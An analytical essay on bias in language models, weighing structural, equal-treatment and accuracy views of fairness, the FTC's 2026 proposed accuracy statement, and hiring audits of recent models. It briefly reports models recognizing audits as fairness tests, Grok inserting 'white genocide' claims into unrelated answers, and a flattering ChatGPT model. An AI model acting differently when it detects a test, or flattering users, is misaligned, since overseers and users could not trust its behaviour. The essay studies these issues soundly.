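The idea that people can be wronged without anyone intending it owes most to the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. In her lecture *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Young (2003) tells the story of Sandy, a white single mother who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her building to convert it into condominiums. An agent goes out of his way to help her find another flat, but those near her job are too expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on a down payment for a car so she can live further out, and settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive from work. The landlord requires a deposit of three months' rent, a common policy. Sandy doesn't have the money and now faces homelessness.

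Nobody in the story broke a rule or wished Sandy ill. Young argues that her situation wasn't bad luck either, since a shortage of affordable housing is a predictable result of how developers, lenders, planners and home buyers normally act. She calls such harms structural injustices. She assumes for the sake of the lecture that Sandy's situation is unjust. *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025) argues that it is, because nobody should face such insecurity in an affluent society where others benefit from the practices that caused it.

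The comparison with generated text is fairly close. If a thousand users each ask a model for a story, each can get a reasonable one even though women rarely hold power across the whole set. No user chose that result, and it may be impossible to trace any later harm to a particular story. But the comparison fails on the injury itself, because Sandy may lose her home, which is obviously bad for her, and it is much less obvious what women lose when a model writes the stories. Young's account explains how an injury can be an injustice when nobody is at fault, but it doesn't show that a portrayal is an injury.

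### The objection that models only mirror society

One objection to the structural view is that a model changes nothing by repeating sexism that is already in the language. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg raised a related objection in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (January 2021). He endorsed most of what Bender and colleagues had written but thought they had presented a political opinion as a fact when they assumed that models should reflect the world as it ought to be. He considered a model that reflects language as people use it at least as legitimate. A model that has never seen a slur can't recognize one, and a scholar who studies political speech needs a model that has learned its ugly patterns. Goldberg suggested that application developers could deal with such output where it would be inappropriate.

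One reply is that models reflect society inaccurately. Yun, Wagner and Heilinger (2024), in *It is not About Bias but Discrimination*, cite a Norwegian study in which models treated occupations as male-dominated although national statistics showed them to be balanced. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* likewise found larger gender gaps in text written by models than in text written by people. This is a good reply when models are inaccurate, but it would not apply to a model that matched the statistics exactly.

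Young's lecture isn't about language models, but it contains a deeper reply to the defence that a model "only reflects society". She argues that social structures exist only through what people keep doing. People move to the suburbs because they think suburbs are nicer. Shops and good schools follow them, city neighbourhoods lose money, and the belief becomes true. Each family only responded to the world as it found it. The landlord who asks Sandy for three months' rent is also copying what other landlords do. Reflecting society is therefore no defence if that is how people and institutions keep society as it is. Kong makes the same point about machine learning systems and counts them among the institutions that sustain inequality.

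I think this reply refutes the claim that a mirror can't do harm, but it doesn't show how much harm a given model does. That depends on what people would have read or written without the model. If a manager would have written Kelly an equally weak letter by hand, using a chatbot to write it has made her no worse off.

Yun and colleagues add that copying the status quo is itself a choice about values. They borrow a scheme from the philosophers Oisín Deery and Katherine Bailey, who classify models by whether their output is descriptively accurate and whether it is morally correct:

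| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Morally correct | Utopia Land | Fantasy Land |
| Morally incorrect | Dilemma Land | Disaster Land |

In an unjust world no model can be in Utopia Land, so developers have to choose between Fantasy Land and Dilemma Land. Yun and colleagues are right that neither choice is neutral, but that doesn't make Fantasy Land better for every purpose. A user who asks what share of nurses are women presumably wants the real figure.

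### The objection that the causal step is assumed

Several steps separate a stereotyped story from a woman losing a promotion, and any of them could fail. Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, surveyed definitions of representational harm and found that all but one type pointed to observable behaviour, such as derogatory language or discrimination. These definitions, which they call "behaviorist", imply that people who see more negative associations will accept them as true, which ignores people's ability to reason and draw on their own experience. Some also refer to an output's resemblance to an existing inequality without explaining whether the output causes the inequality or only reflects it.

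Associating a group with something negative isn't always wrong either. A model that describes less-educated people as less creditworthy may be correct, and the information could help a government design better policy. Removing the association could lead lenders to approve loans without the support that borrowers need.

Chien and Danks propose to locate the harm in changes to what people believe, feel or pay attention to. If an algorithm wrongly labels someone a credit risk but the bank lends to them anyway, they lose no money, but they are still harmed if they now think less of themselves. Their proposal makes the causal step testable, and psychologists already have questionnaires for stress, social anxiety and similar effects. But Chien and Danks acknowledge that tracing a person's low self-esteem to particular conversations with a chatbot could take years or decades of follow-up. Experiments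 that expose people to biased text can test only the shorter-term effects.

Other researchers try to show that the harm doesn't depend on any later change in readers. Corvi and colleagues use speech-act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin developed to explain how people do things with words. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" utters a string of words (the locution), makes a request by uttering them (the illocution), and causes effects, such as the listener passing the salt (the perlocution). Similarly, the sentence "Gay men are not very masculine" is a string of words, an act of stereotyping, and a cause of later effects.

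Corvi and colleagues count the entrenchment of a social hierarchy among these effects, and by their definition it happens as soon as the system produces the output. This definition seems too broad. If a model writes a stereotyped story and the user deletes it unread, the definition implies that the story has already entrenched a hierarchy, and it is hard to see how it could have.

The speech-act account also covers only part of the structural argument. Corvi and colleagues classify individual utterances, and they say their framework would need adapting to deal with distributions. A thousand stories with male villains may contain no utterance that stereotypes anyone, so the framework has no act to classify. It works best for pointwise stereotyping, the kind that critics of the structural view most readily accept as a problem.

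### Demeaning patterns

Yun and colleagues avoid the causal step differently, by using the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman's account of discrimination. Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. To demean someone is to express that they are of lower worth, from a position of power that gives the expression force. Hellman requires that the discriminator be able to lower the person's status, but not that the status fall.

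They apply this to a 2021 study by Li Lucy and David Bamman, who had GPT-3 write stories from single sentences sampled from 402 English-language works of fiction. GPT-3 tended to associate female characters with family, emotions and body parts, and male characters with politics, war, sports and crime. The stereotypes were strong enough to cancel out the effect of prompts that described a woman with words associated with power. Hellman's account fits such results better than speech-act theory does, because a pattern can express something that none of its parts does. For example, a company that hung only men's portraits on its walls would convey a message about women that no single portrait would.

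The argument is weaker on power. Yun and colleagues note that organizations use language models in debt collection, and that even the military is experimenting with them. But a model that helps to collect debts has power over debtors, and that power doesn't extend to a short story by the same model. The argument would be stronger with some reason to think that readers treat generated text as authoritative.

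*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) argues that models reach a huge audience and that people often see their output as objective. "Epistemic injustice" is the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wrongs that people suffer as knowers. In testimonial injustice, listeners give someone too little credibility because of prejudice. The paper's example is Flint, Michigan, where officials repeatedly dismissed residents who complained that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage after the city changed its supply. Researchers later found alarming levels of lead. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't fully understand an experience, or make others understand it, because their society lacks the concepts for it. Transgender people have often faced this problem.

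Generated text can contribute to both. For example, a chatbot that had learned about Flint mainly from official statements might tell people that the water was safe. People who believed it would be trusting the chatbot too much, in addition to the usual problem of trusting the residents too little. Kay and colleagues call this amplified testimonial injustice, and distinguish it from the manipulative kind, in which someone deliberately uses a model to fabricate offensive content. A model may also lack the concepts to describe a marginalized group's experience, or give some groups worse access to information than others, for instance because of the language they speak.

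This better explains what a group loses when no one insults it. Its members lose the ability to make themselves heard and understood. Other people lose too, since everyone in Flint needed to know about the lead. The size of the loss depends on how much people trust chatbots over each other, so a narrower form of the causal question remains. The cases Kay and colleagues collect show that such injustices occur, but were not designed to measure how common they are.

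### The objection that "harm" is stretched too far

Some definitions of harm are broad enough to include opinions that many people hold in good faith. The taxonomy of Corvi and colleagues lists calling a group "so brave in the face of so much adversity" as an example of demeaning language. Under erasure, it lists the statement that a group "shouldn't get special treatment" because of some characteristic, which is close to a plain statement of the equal-treatment view. If the taxonomy is right, a chatbot that explains and endorses this view is doing harm, and the definition of harm has settled a political dispute in favor of one side.

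Corvi and colleagues can reply that a precise list is better than a vague one. They want to separate disputes about what counts as harm from disputes about how to measure it, and a critic can now reject one entry and keep the rest. Their list also addresses a problem that evaluators have reported. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose job was to evaluate systems built on language models. Seven said that some public tests lacked a clear definition of what they measured, or any link to a theory of it. One described getting a score and then having to ask "when will this number become problematic?" The sample is small, and few of the people approached agreed to take part, so the study can't show how common these complaints are. A more detailed list of harmful acts would help with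 the definitions, but evaluators would still need a threshold for deciding when a score indicates a problem.

### Why holders of the view think harm is asymmetric

According to the structural view, calling a woman "emotional" in a reference letter is usually worse than calling a man "emotional". This could mean that the word does more damage to her or that the same damage is morally worse when done to her, and the two claims need different support.

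One argument that the word does more damage to women is that it fits a pattern readers already know. A woman may also meet the description in performance reviews, films and the next letter, while a man may meet it only once. Kong cites a similar point by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who says that a single act of discrimination against someone with green eyes doesn't create structural inequality, because society has no stable system that ranks people by eye colour. But familiarity could also reduce the damage, since a reader who has met a stereotype many times may learn nothing from another example, whereas an unfamiliar claim about men might change their mind. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question that the existence of a hierarchy doesn't settle.

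The moral claim can rest on a principle that Hellman offers separately from her account of demeaning. If an action would compound an earlier injustice, that is a reason against it. Suppose a biased manager denied Kelly a promotion, and Joseph never applied for one. A model writes both of them accurate letters that mention their junior rank, and an employer turns both down. The letters treat them identically, but only Kelly's lets the manager's bias affect a new decision. This reason against mentioning her rank isn't absolute, and it has to be weighed against others, such as an employer's need to know an applicant's rank.

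Chien and Danks defend a different kind of asymmetry. A model asked what a computer scientist looks like might describe only white and Asian men. A more varied answer would make it easier for women to imagine themselves in the field, and perhaps slightly harder for men. Chien and Danks think we should measure the men's loss against a moral baseline, meaning what people would be entitled to in a fair situation, rather than against the status quo. The men's extra encouragement came from a biased history, so taking it away may be permissible, though Chien and Danks don't claim it is always obligatory.

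This argument can justify removing an unearned advantage, but not pushing men below the baseline. The baseline is also hard to define. Chien and Danks suggest that it should reflect the fact that anyone with the right skills can be a computer scientist. That rules out an answer containing only men, but it doesn't settle whether women should make up a fifth of the examples or half. Without a figure, two people could accept the argument and still disagree about whether a particular correction had gone too far. The same problem arises with the newer hiring models that Gao and colleagues studied, where the direction of bias had reversed.

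A rule that weighed harms by race alone would count Sandy, who is white, among the advantaged while she looks for somewhere to sleep. Young's account avoids this problem because it concerns positions in a structure, and Sandy's position in the housing market is bad. A careful version of the asymmetry would therefore weigh harms according to which hierarchy a text bears on. Text that portrays poor tenants as irresponsible would then count as a serious harm to Sandy, whatever her race. Someone who holds the equal-treatment view would object to any such weighting, since Joseph did nothing to create the hierarchy and would lose the same job because of a worse letter.

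## The equal-treatment and accuracy views

On the equal-treatment view, Joseph's complaint about a weaker letter doesn't depend on how men in general are doing. Many people confuse this view with the accuracy view because supporters of either tend to object when developers adjust a model to help a disadvantaged group. But they object for different reasons, and in some cases they should disagree with each other.

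OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes one such case, a request for five simple projects for "ECE". ChatGPT suggested early childhood education projects to a user with a woman's name, and electrical and computer engineering projects to a user with a man's. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that equal numbers of men and women ask this, and that 90% of the women mean childhood education and 90% of the men mean engineering. A model that guesses from the name is right for 90% of users, while a model that gives everyone the same answer is right for 50%. On the accuracy view, guessing is better than giving everyone the same answer, and asking which ECE the user meant is better still. On the equal-treatment view, the guess is discrimination, and a female engineering student who gets childhood education projects has good reason to complain.

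### One rule for every group

If d(s, g) is the model's decision on a file s from a member of group g, the equal-treatment rule for two groups m and f is:

d(s, m) = d(s, f) for every s

The equal-treatment view forbids what economists call direct discrimination, whichever group it favours, so a 3-point gap against men is as serious as a 3-point gap against women. It also requires more than an average gap of zero. A model that favours women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs by 10 points each could have an average gap of zero and still discriminate in every case.

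The rule appeals largely because people can test it without first agreeing on which groups are disadvantaged. Someone who thinks employers still disfavour women and someone who thinks they now disfavour men can run the same paired audit and accept its result. The structural view requires ranking groups by disadvantage, and no single ranking suits a model with users all over the world. Hindus are a large majority in India and a small minority in Pakistan. The ranking can also depend on the setting within one country, since American women earn most university degrees but hold a minority of top corporate jobs. The rule also protects individuals. Joseph may be poor, or ill, or the first in his family to finish school, and a developer who discounts his loss because other men are doing well will overlook this.

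Legal scholars call the underlying idea anti-classification, because it treats any sorting of people by race or sex as wrong. Its most famous expression is Justice John Marshall Harlan's statement that "Our constitution is color-blind," from his dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), in which the Supreme Court upheld racially segregated railway carriages. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 protects "any individual" from discrimination at work. In *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail* (1976), the Court applied that protection to two white men whose employer had fired them over stolen antifreeze but kept a Black colleague accused of the same theft. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the justices unanimously rejected a rule requiring extra evidence from members of majority groups.

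The structural view's legal counterpart is called anti-subordination. Owen Fiss argued in 1976 that equality law should target practices that keep a group at the bottom, whether or not those practices mention the group. People in this tradition often point out that Harlan, in the same paragraph of his dissent, expected white Americans to stay dominant "for all time", so he could evidently imagine colour-blind law coexisting with a racial hierarchy. This suggests that his rule may not be enough, though it is hardly an argument against the rule, which would have struck down the segregation law before him.

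### Two laboratory studies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one of the first large tests of this kind. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model write 70 scenarios, such as a loan application, in which "yes" was always the good outcome for the person. They filled in nine ages, three genders and five races, which gives 9 × 3 × 5 = 135 versions of each scenario and 9,450 prompts. In essence, they compared p, the probability that Claude 2 would answer yes, with p₀, the probability for a 60-year-old white man:

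score = log [ p / (1 − p) ] − log [ p₀ / (1 − p₀) ]

A score of zero means equal treatment. If Claude 2 would approve the white man half the time and someone else 60% of the time, the other person's score is about 0.41. Women, non-binary people and non-white people tended to score above zero, and people older than 60 scored below it. The gaps were larger when the prompt stated a person's race and gender than when it gave only a name.

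Tamkin and colleagues called these results positive and negative discrimination and looked for ways to reduce both, which is the symmetry principle in practice. Evidence of a model favouring women and racial minorities goes back at least to Claude 2, although the cases were invented and Anthropic did not endorse using its models for such decisions. The 2026 hiring audits have much the same design.

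Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI studied "first-person" fairness, which means fairness toward the people who talk to a chatbot. They repeated real requests with different names attached to the user and had a second model compare the answers. The answers were equally good on average whatever the name suggested about gender or race. Around 0.1% of cases overall showed a difference that reflected a harmful stereotype, rising to about 1% for some tasks in older models. Requests for stories had some of the highest rates.

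This study also shows that the equal-treatment rule is hard to apply to text. A loan decision is either yes or no, so any consistent difference counts. But a chatbot rarely writes the same story twice, even for the same user, so researchers have to decide which differences matter. OpenAI's researchers chose harmful stereotypes, and recognizing those requires knowing something about how society treats different groups. A stricter researcher could instead count every systematic difference in wording. That test wouldn't rely on social theory, but it would also flag differences that probably never kept anyone from getting a job, such as the auxiliary verbs in Hannah's letters.

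### Disadvantage already in the record

Duke Power's diploma rule would have passed a paired audit because it did not depend on race. A language model that screened applicants by the same rule would also pass, even if it rejected many more Black applicants than white applicants.

Holders of the equal-treatment view can reply that the fault lay at an earlier stage. This reply works well in Kelly's case, because an auditor can test ChatGPT and a developer can fix it. It helps the Duke Power workers less, because their state had run segregated schools. On this view, those schools were wrong, but fixing them in 1966 would have come too late for a man who applied that year.

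A second reply is that not every injustice is discrimination, and that societies can address other injustices without sorting people by group. A government could, for example, pay for night school for anyone without a diploma. An employer who tried to compensate by race would have to guess how much each applicant had lost, and would sometimes prefer a Black applicant from a good school to a white applicant from a terrible one. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), made a related argument in August 2026, when the agency announced that it would stop pursuing disparate-impact claims. He said that such liability "pushes businesses to make race-based decisions" to avoid legal trouble. According to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026), the FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, will still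 pursue disparate treatment in lending.

These replies are stronger against quotas than against *Griggs*, which didn't require Duke Power to prefer Black applicants. Dropping a useless requirement treats everyone alike, so someone who holds the equal-treatment view can support it. But a paired audit would not have prompted anyone to look for such a requirement.

The rule also gives little guidance on text that isn't addressed to, or about, a particular person. If a model writes a thousand stories with male villains for users who gave no name, an auditor has no name to swap. A defender of the view might say that the model has treated nobody worse than anybody else here. The rule also needs exceptions where group membership is relevant, as it is for some medical symptoms.

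### The case for accuracy

A woman preparing for a salary negotiation might ask a chatbot what men and women in her job earn. If the developer disliked the pay gap and trained the model to report equal figures, she will probably ask for less than she could get. The adjustment then hurts one of the people it was meant to protect, and she can't correct for it because she doesn't know about it. Campaigners against the pay gap need the true figures even more than she does.

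The accuracy view generalizes from cases like this. People increasingly ask chatbots questions whose answers they can't easily check, and a developer who slants those answers for a good cause substitutes its own judgment for theirs. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, gives the most defensible version: people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its makers built it to pursue goals users wouldn't expect. This version requires developers to be honest about their aims, which is easier than making every answer accurate.

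Unlike the equal-treatment view, the accuracy view allows a model to use someone's group as a clue if doing so makes it more accurate. Using gender would be acceptable, for example, if it helped to predict who would repay a loan. A model that gave men and women the same wrong salary figures would satisfy the equal-treatment view but not the accuracy view. American officials have used both views against the same Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the Justice Department made an equal-treatment argument in April 2026, when it said the law's original version compelled developers to discriminate. The FTC's argument against the revised law is about deception, which is an accuracy concern.

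### The FTC's proposed statement

The FTC's argument is the clearest official statement of the accuracy view. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directed the agency to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC responded on July 1, 2026, almost four months late, with its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which it voted 2–0 to publish.

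The argument starts from advertising that promises accuracy, such as Anthropic's marketing of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of its Grok chatbot as "truth-seeking". The FTC thinks companies also make this promise implicitly because, in the law firm ZwillGen's summary of the reasoning, the point of such a product is to give the best output that current technology and resources allow. To show that consumers rely on this promise, the FTC cites a figure from a Forbes column about Anthropic's research that over 90% of users do no further fact-checking.

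On this argument, a company breaks the promise if it quietly trains its model to put another goal ahead of accuracy. The FTC's example is a developer who has a model correct what they regard as "historical injustices" in the facts. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids practices likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions, and the agency concludes that hidden steering may mislead consumers in this way. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that this reasoning could cover companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses.

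Ordinary mistakes caused by technical limits don't violate Section 5 of the FTC Act on their own, and neither do efforts to block illegal content or prevent cyberattacks, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026). A company can also pursue other goals if it discloses them prominently enough, but a line in the terms of service isn't sufficient. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that the FTC's legal theory therefore applies to companies' claims about their models, not to the models' output. A company may build a model with any political slant as long as it doesn't misrepresent that slant.

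In the last step of its argument, the FTC relies on preemption, the rule that federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. The FTC reasons that a developer who is liable for uneven results between groups may distort accurate outputs to avoid lawsuits, and that a state can't excuse a company from the federal ban on deception. But the FTC also offers disclosure as a solution, which weakens this argument. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that a company could comply with both laws by telling users clearly that it puts compliance with state law first. If so, the state law doesn't force anyone to deceive. Moriarty thinks this leaves the FTC with only the claim that state law obstructs the purposes of Congress, which is based on a doctrine that courts have narrowed. The FTC says only that state law gives way "to the extent it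 conflicts" with federal law, and it doesn't show that any state law does.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) isn't final. The public had until July 31 to comment, and at the end of August the official record still listed it as proposed, with no effective date. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Even a final version would only describe how the agency interprets existing law.

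### What consumers expect, and who decides what is accurate

In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, argued against the FTC using the agency's own test. EPIC said that a reasonable consumer expects companies to obey the law, including state law and civil rights law, and expects not to face discrimination when applying for a job, a flat or a loan. On this argument, a company that tests for bias and removes it is doing what consumers already assume it does, so companies mislead consumers by failing to do this, not by doing it.

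EPIC cites a poll in which 75% of respondents supported making companies prove that AI systems used for jobs, loans and housing don't discriminate. This is weaker evidence of people's expectations than it looks, because people may support a requirement precisely because they doubt that companies meet it. The argument also has a gap, because the employer usually buys the screening software and reads the advertising, while the applicant may not know that the software exists. The advertising therefore didn't create the applicant's expectations. Still, the FTC has offered no better evidence about expectations. Its 90% figure shows that people trust chatbots, but not what they trust them to do.

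EPIC also argued that algorithmic discrimination is itself an unfair practice under Section 5. It pointed to the FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, in which the agency found that the company's facial recognition system had especially harmed women and Black, Asian and Latino customers. One week after EPIC filed its comments, the FTC gave up all "unfair discrimination" claims. EPIC says that only Congress can override state law, and Congress has refused to do so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a bill.

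Three digital-rights groups challenge the idea of accuracy in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). They argue that developers have no unaltered model to go back to, because a model is a poor assistant until post-training, which always involves human choices. In the strictest technical sense, a language model is accurate if it matches the statistics of its training text, and a model can do that very well and still be wrong about the world. The groups think asking whether a whole model is accurate makes as little sense as asking whether a search engine's ranking is.

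Their main legal objection is that the government may not make itself the judge of truth. They argue that nobody would accept an agency that made newspapers carry a warning whenever it thought ideology had distorted the facts, and that a future FTC could use the same power over answers about vaccines or the climate. They also doubt that this FTC would be even-handed. It gives "equity" as an example of a suspect objective, but they say it has never acted against xAI, whose chatbot Grok at one point kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects.

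These are good reasons to worry about an agency that enforces accuracy, but someone could accept them all and still think developers ought to be accurate. Anyone who applies the accuracy view consistently must also condemn Grok's behaviour. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its co-signatories also support some forms of disclosure, such as publishing a model's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives it. That brings them fairly close to Sayyed, who also wants users to know what a model's makers are aiming for.

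Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* goes too far when it warns that the FTC could punish a company because its model included information about slavery. The FTC's example is about replacing a correct answer with an incorrect one, which a true statement about slavery doesn't do. The underlying worry is more reasonable, since the FTC concedes that the line around bias "may be difficult to draw", and a cautious company might avoid the subject.

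### Letters and stories

The accuracy of a reference letter is harder to judge than that of a salary figure. Kelly may really be "great to work with", and Joseph may really be "a standout in the industry". Even if every sentence in both letters were true, the letters would still mislead an employer about two people with identical careers.

On the accuracy view, if the two careers are the same and the name carries no information about the work, two different letters can't both be the best summary of the facts. At least one is worse than it should be, and fixing it makes the model more accurate. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center similarly argues, against the FTC, that a decade of research contradicts the idea that removing bias makes a system less accurate. The accuracy and equal-treatment views therefore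 agree about letters, and both count against the ones ChatGPT wrote in 2023.

The FTC's version of the view is awkward to apply to the same letters. If a model learned from its training text to write weaker letters for women, that is a technical limitation, which the FTC doesn't treat as deceptive on its own. A developer who notices and corrects the bias has made a deliberate choice about outputs, and may have to explain why the correction isn't steering. This gives companies a reason to leave learned biases alone. The FTC could answer that users expect corrections towards the facts anyway, and that a company also deceives people if it advertises accuracy while knowing its letters are biased. Both answers seem right, but cautious company lawyers would want the statement to include them.

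It is also unclear whom the accuracy is meant to serve. A manager who asks ChatGPT for a reference usually wants a flattering one, while the employer who reads it wants to know whom to hire. Under the accuracy view, a model should both tell the truth and do what the user asked, but these can conflict in a reference letter. The FTC's standard is mostly about the user, so it would presumably allow a letter that exaggerates Joseph's talents at his manager's request, even if that hurts Kelly's chances.

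Stories have no facts to get right, so if a user asks for a fantasy story and doesn't mention the villain's gender, the model could follow older fantasy novels, crime statistics, or a coin toss. All three could be called accurate to something, and the first two would give mostly male villains. A defender of the accuracy view would naturally reply that the user's request should decide the villain's gender where it can, and that the developer should otherwise aim for the story the user would like best. The developer may alter the model to do this. Doctors' advice also involves judgment, and we can still distinguish a doctor who is trying to help the patient from one who prescribes whatever a drug company pays for.

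On this reply, everything depends on the developer's motive. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says that OpenAI changed an overly flattering model because it thought customers distrusted flattery, and calls this a subjective editorial decision. A developer could add female villains for a similar reason, because readers get bored with male ones. It could also add them to change how readers think about women, and the FTC would want it to disclose that sort of aim. The stories might be identical, and a reader could not tell which motive was behind them.

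## Do models still disadvantage marginalized groups in decisions and records?

Hiring is the easiest place to check which groups current models favor, because an auditor can count who gets an interview. Economists have also measured the behavior of human employers, which provides a benchmark. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies and found a gap of 2.1 points, or 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation.

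### Hiring audits

Gao and colleagues gave 14 language models much the same test in June 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each, which made 24,024 pairs per model. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed. The model played an HR manager, saw one applicant at a time, and answered "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer a phone interview. In the table, a positive number means the model favoured white applicants.

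| Model | Gap in interview rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-oss-120b | below zero (not significant) |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 |
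| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, passed only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the total. Every later model either had no clear gap or favoured Black applicants, although the small gaps for Gemini and Grok are not statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models at once. The pattern for gender was similar in the 13 models with complete data. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, ten models favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku, and two had no gap.

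This is good evidence that recent models don't copy the human preference for white names when a name is the only difference. It is weaker evidence that the bias reversed between 2023 and 2024, because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only older model in the comparison. Claude 2 also came out in 2023, and in Anthropic's tests it already favoured women and non-white people. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training shifted race and gender bias together, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Claude 3 Haiku fits this explanation badly because it has the largest gap in favour of women but no clear gap by race.

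Comparisons with human employers also need care, because the same gap in percentage points matters more when few applicants succeed. When employers call back 6.5% of Black applicants, a rate 3.2 points higher for white applicants means about 50% more callbacks. If a model passes half of all applicants, a gap of 2 points changes someone's chances by only about 4%.

A small average gap can hide many cases of unequal treatment. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Its gap of 3.01 points implies that it passed only the Black applicant in about 2,180 of these pairs and only the white applicant in about 1,460. Someone with the equal-treatment view would object to all 3,643, but the average reflects only the difference of about 720 between those two counts.

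Gao and colleagues also asked for one-word answers and switched off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 models. An employer's software might instead have a model reason about each candidate or score candidates against a long list of requirements. The setting can greatly affect the results. Keita and colleagues' *Before a Human Reads the Name* cites a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context to the prompts produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

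Some newer models show almost no gap in either direction. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medicine to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. The callback gap in hiring was 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher, which may reflect a real but tiny preference. List order mattered at least as much as race, with the applicant listed first gaining about a tenth of a place in the ranking.

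Vohra and Ravikiran also found a reason to distrust some side-by-side audits. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test in about 89% of cases. They responded the same way when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties aren't evidence of a hidden preference. But a test that a model recognizes is a poor guide to how it behaves at other times. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings in which the applicants also differed in quality. In those, the models mentioned a fairness test unprompted only 2% of the time, and the study still detected no racial gap.

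The evidence for that null result is strongest in hiring. In lending and medicine, the rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as one an earlier study reported. The applications also came from only 12 invented profiles in each field. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) likewise found little or no bias in four models, either by race or by Indian surnames associated with legally protected castes.

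Some recent audits still find that models disadvantage Black applicants. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes a 2025 audit by Jiafu An and colleagues in which models such as GPT-4o gave Black women higher scores but Black men lower ones. An average over all Black applicants could hide this difference. The paper also cites a 2024 audit by Wilson and Caliskan of models that match résumés to jobs by similarity rather than generate text. Those models favoured white names in 85% of comparisons. An employer may use this kind of software to find candidates before a chatbot assesses any of them.

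### Pay and the wording of advertisements

A model that prefers to hire women may still offer them less money. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven models 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns. In separate requests, they asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what pay to offer. Across the models, women were 14.46% more likely to get the job, and they usually got higher ratings too. But every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average. In the worst case, Mistral offered women in consulting 89 cents for every dollar it offered men, despite instructions to be fair and unbiased. Across all industries, the gap was under 3 cents.

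The paper appeared in April 2026, but it comes from a 2024 thesis and the models are even older, so it can't show that current models underpay women. It also adds to the doubts about a clean reversal in 2024, because Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4 date from 2023 and the models as a group already favored women in hiring.

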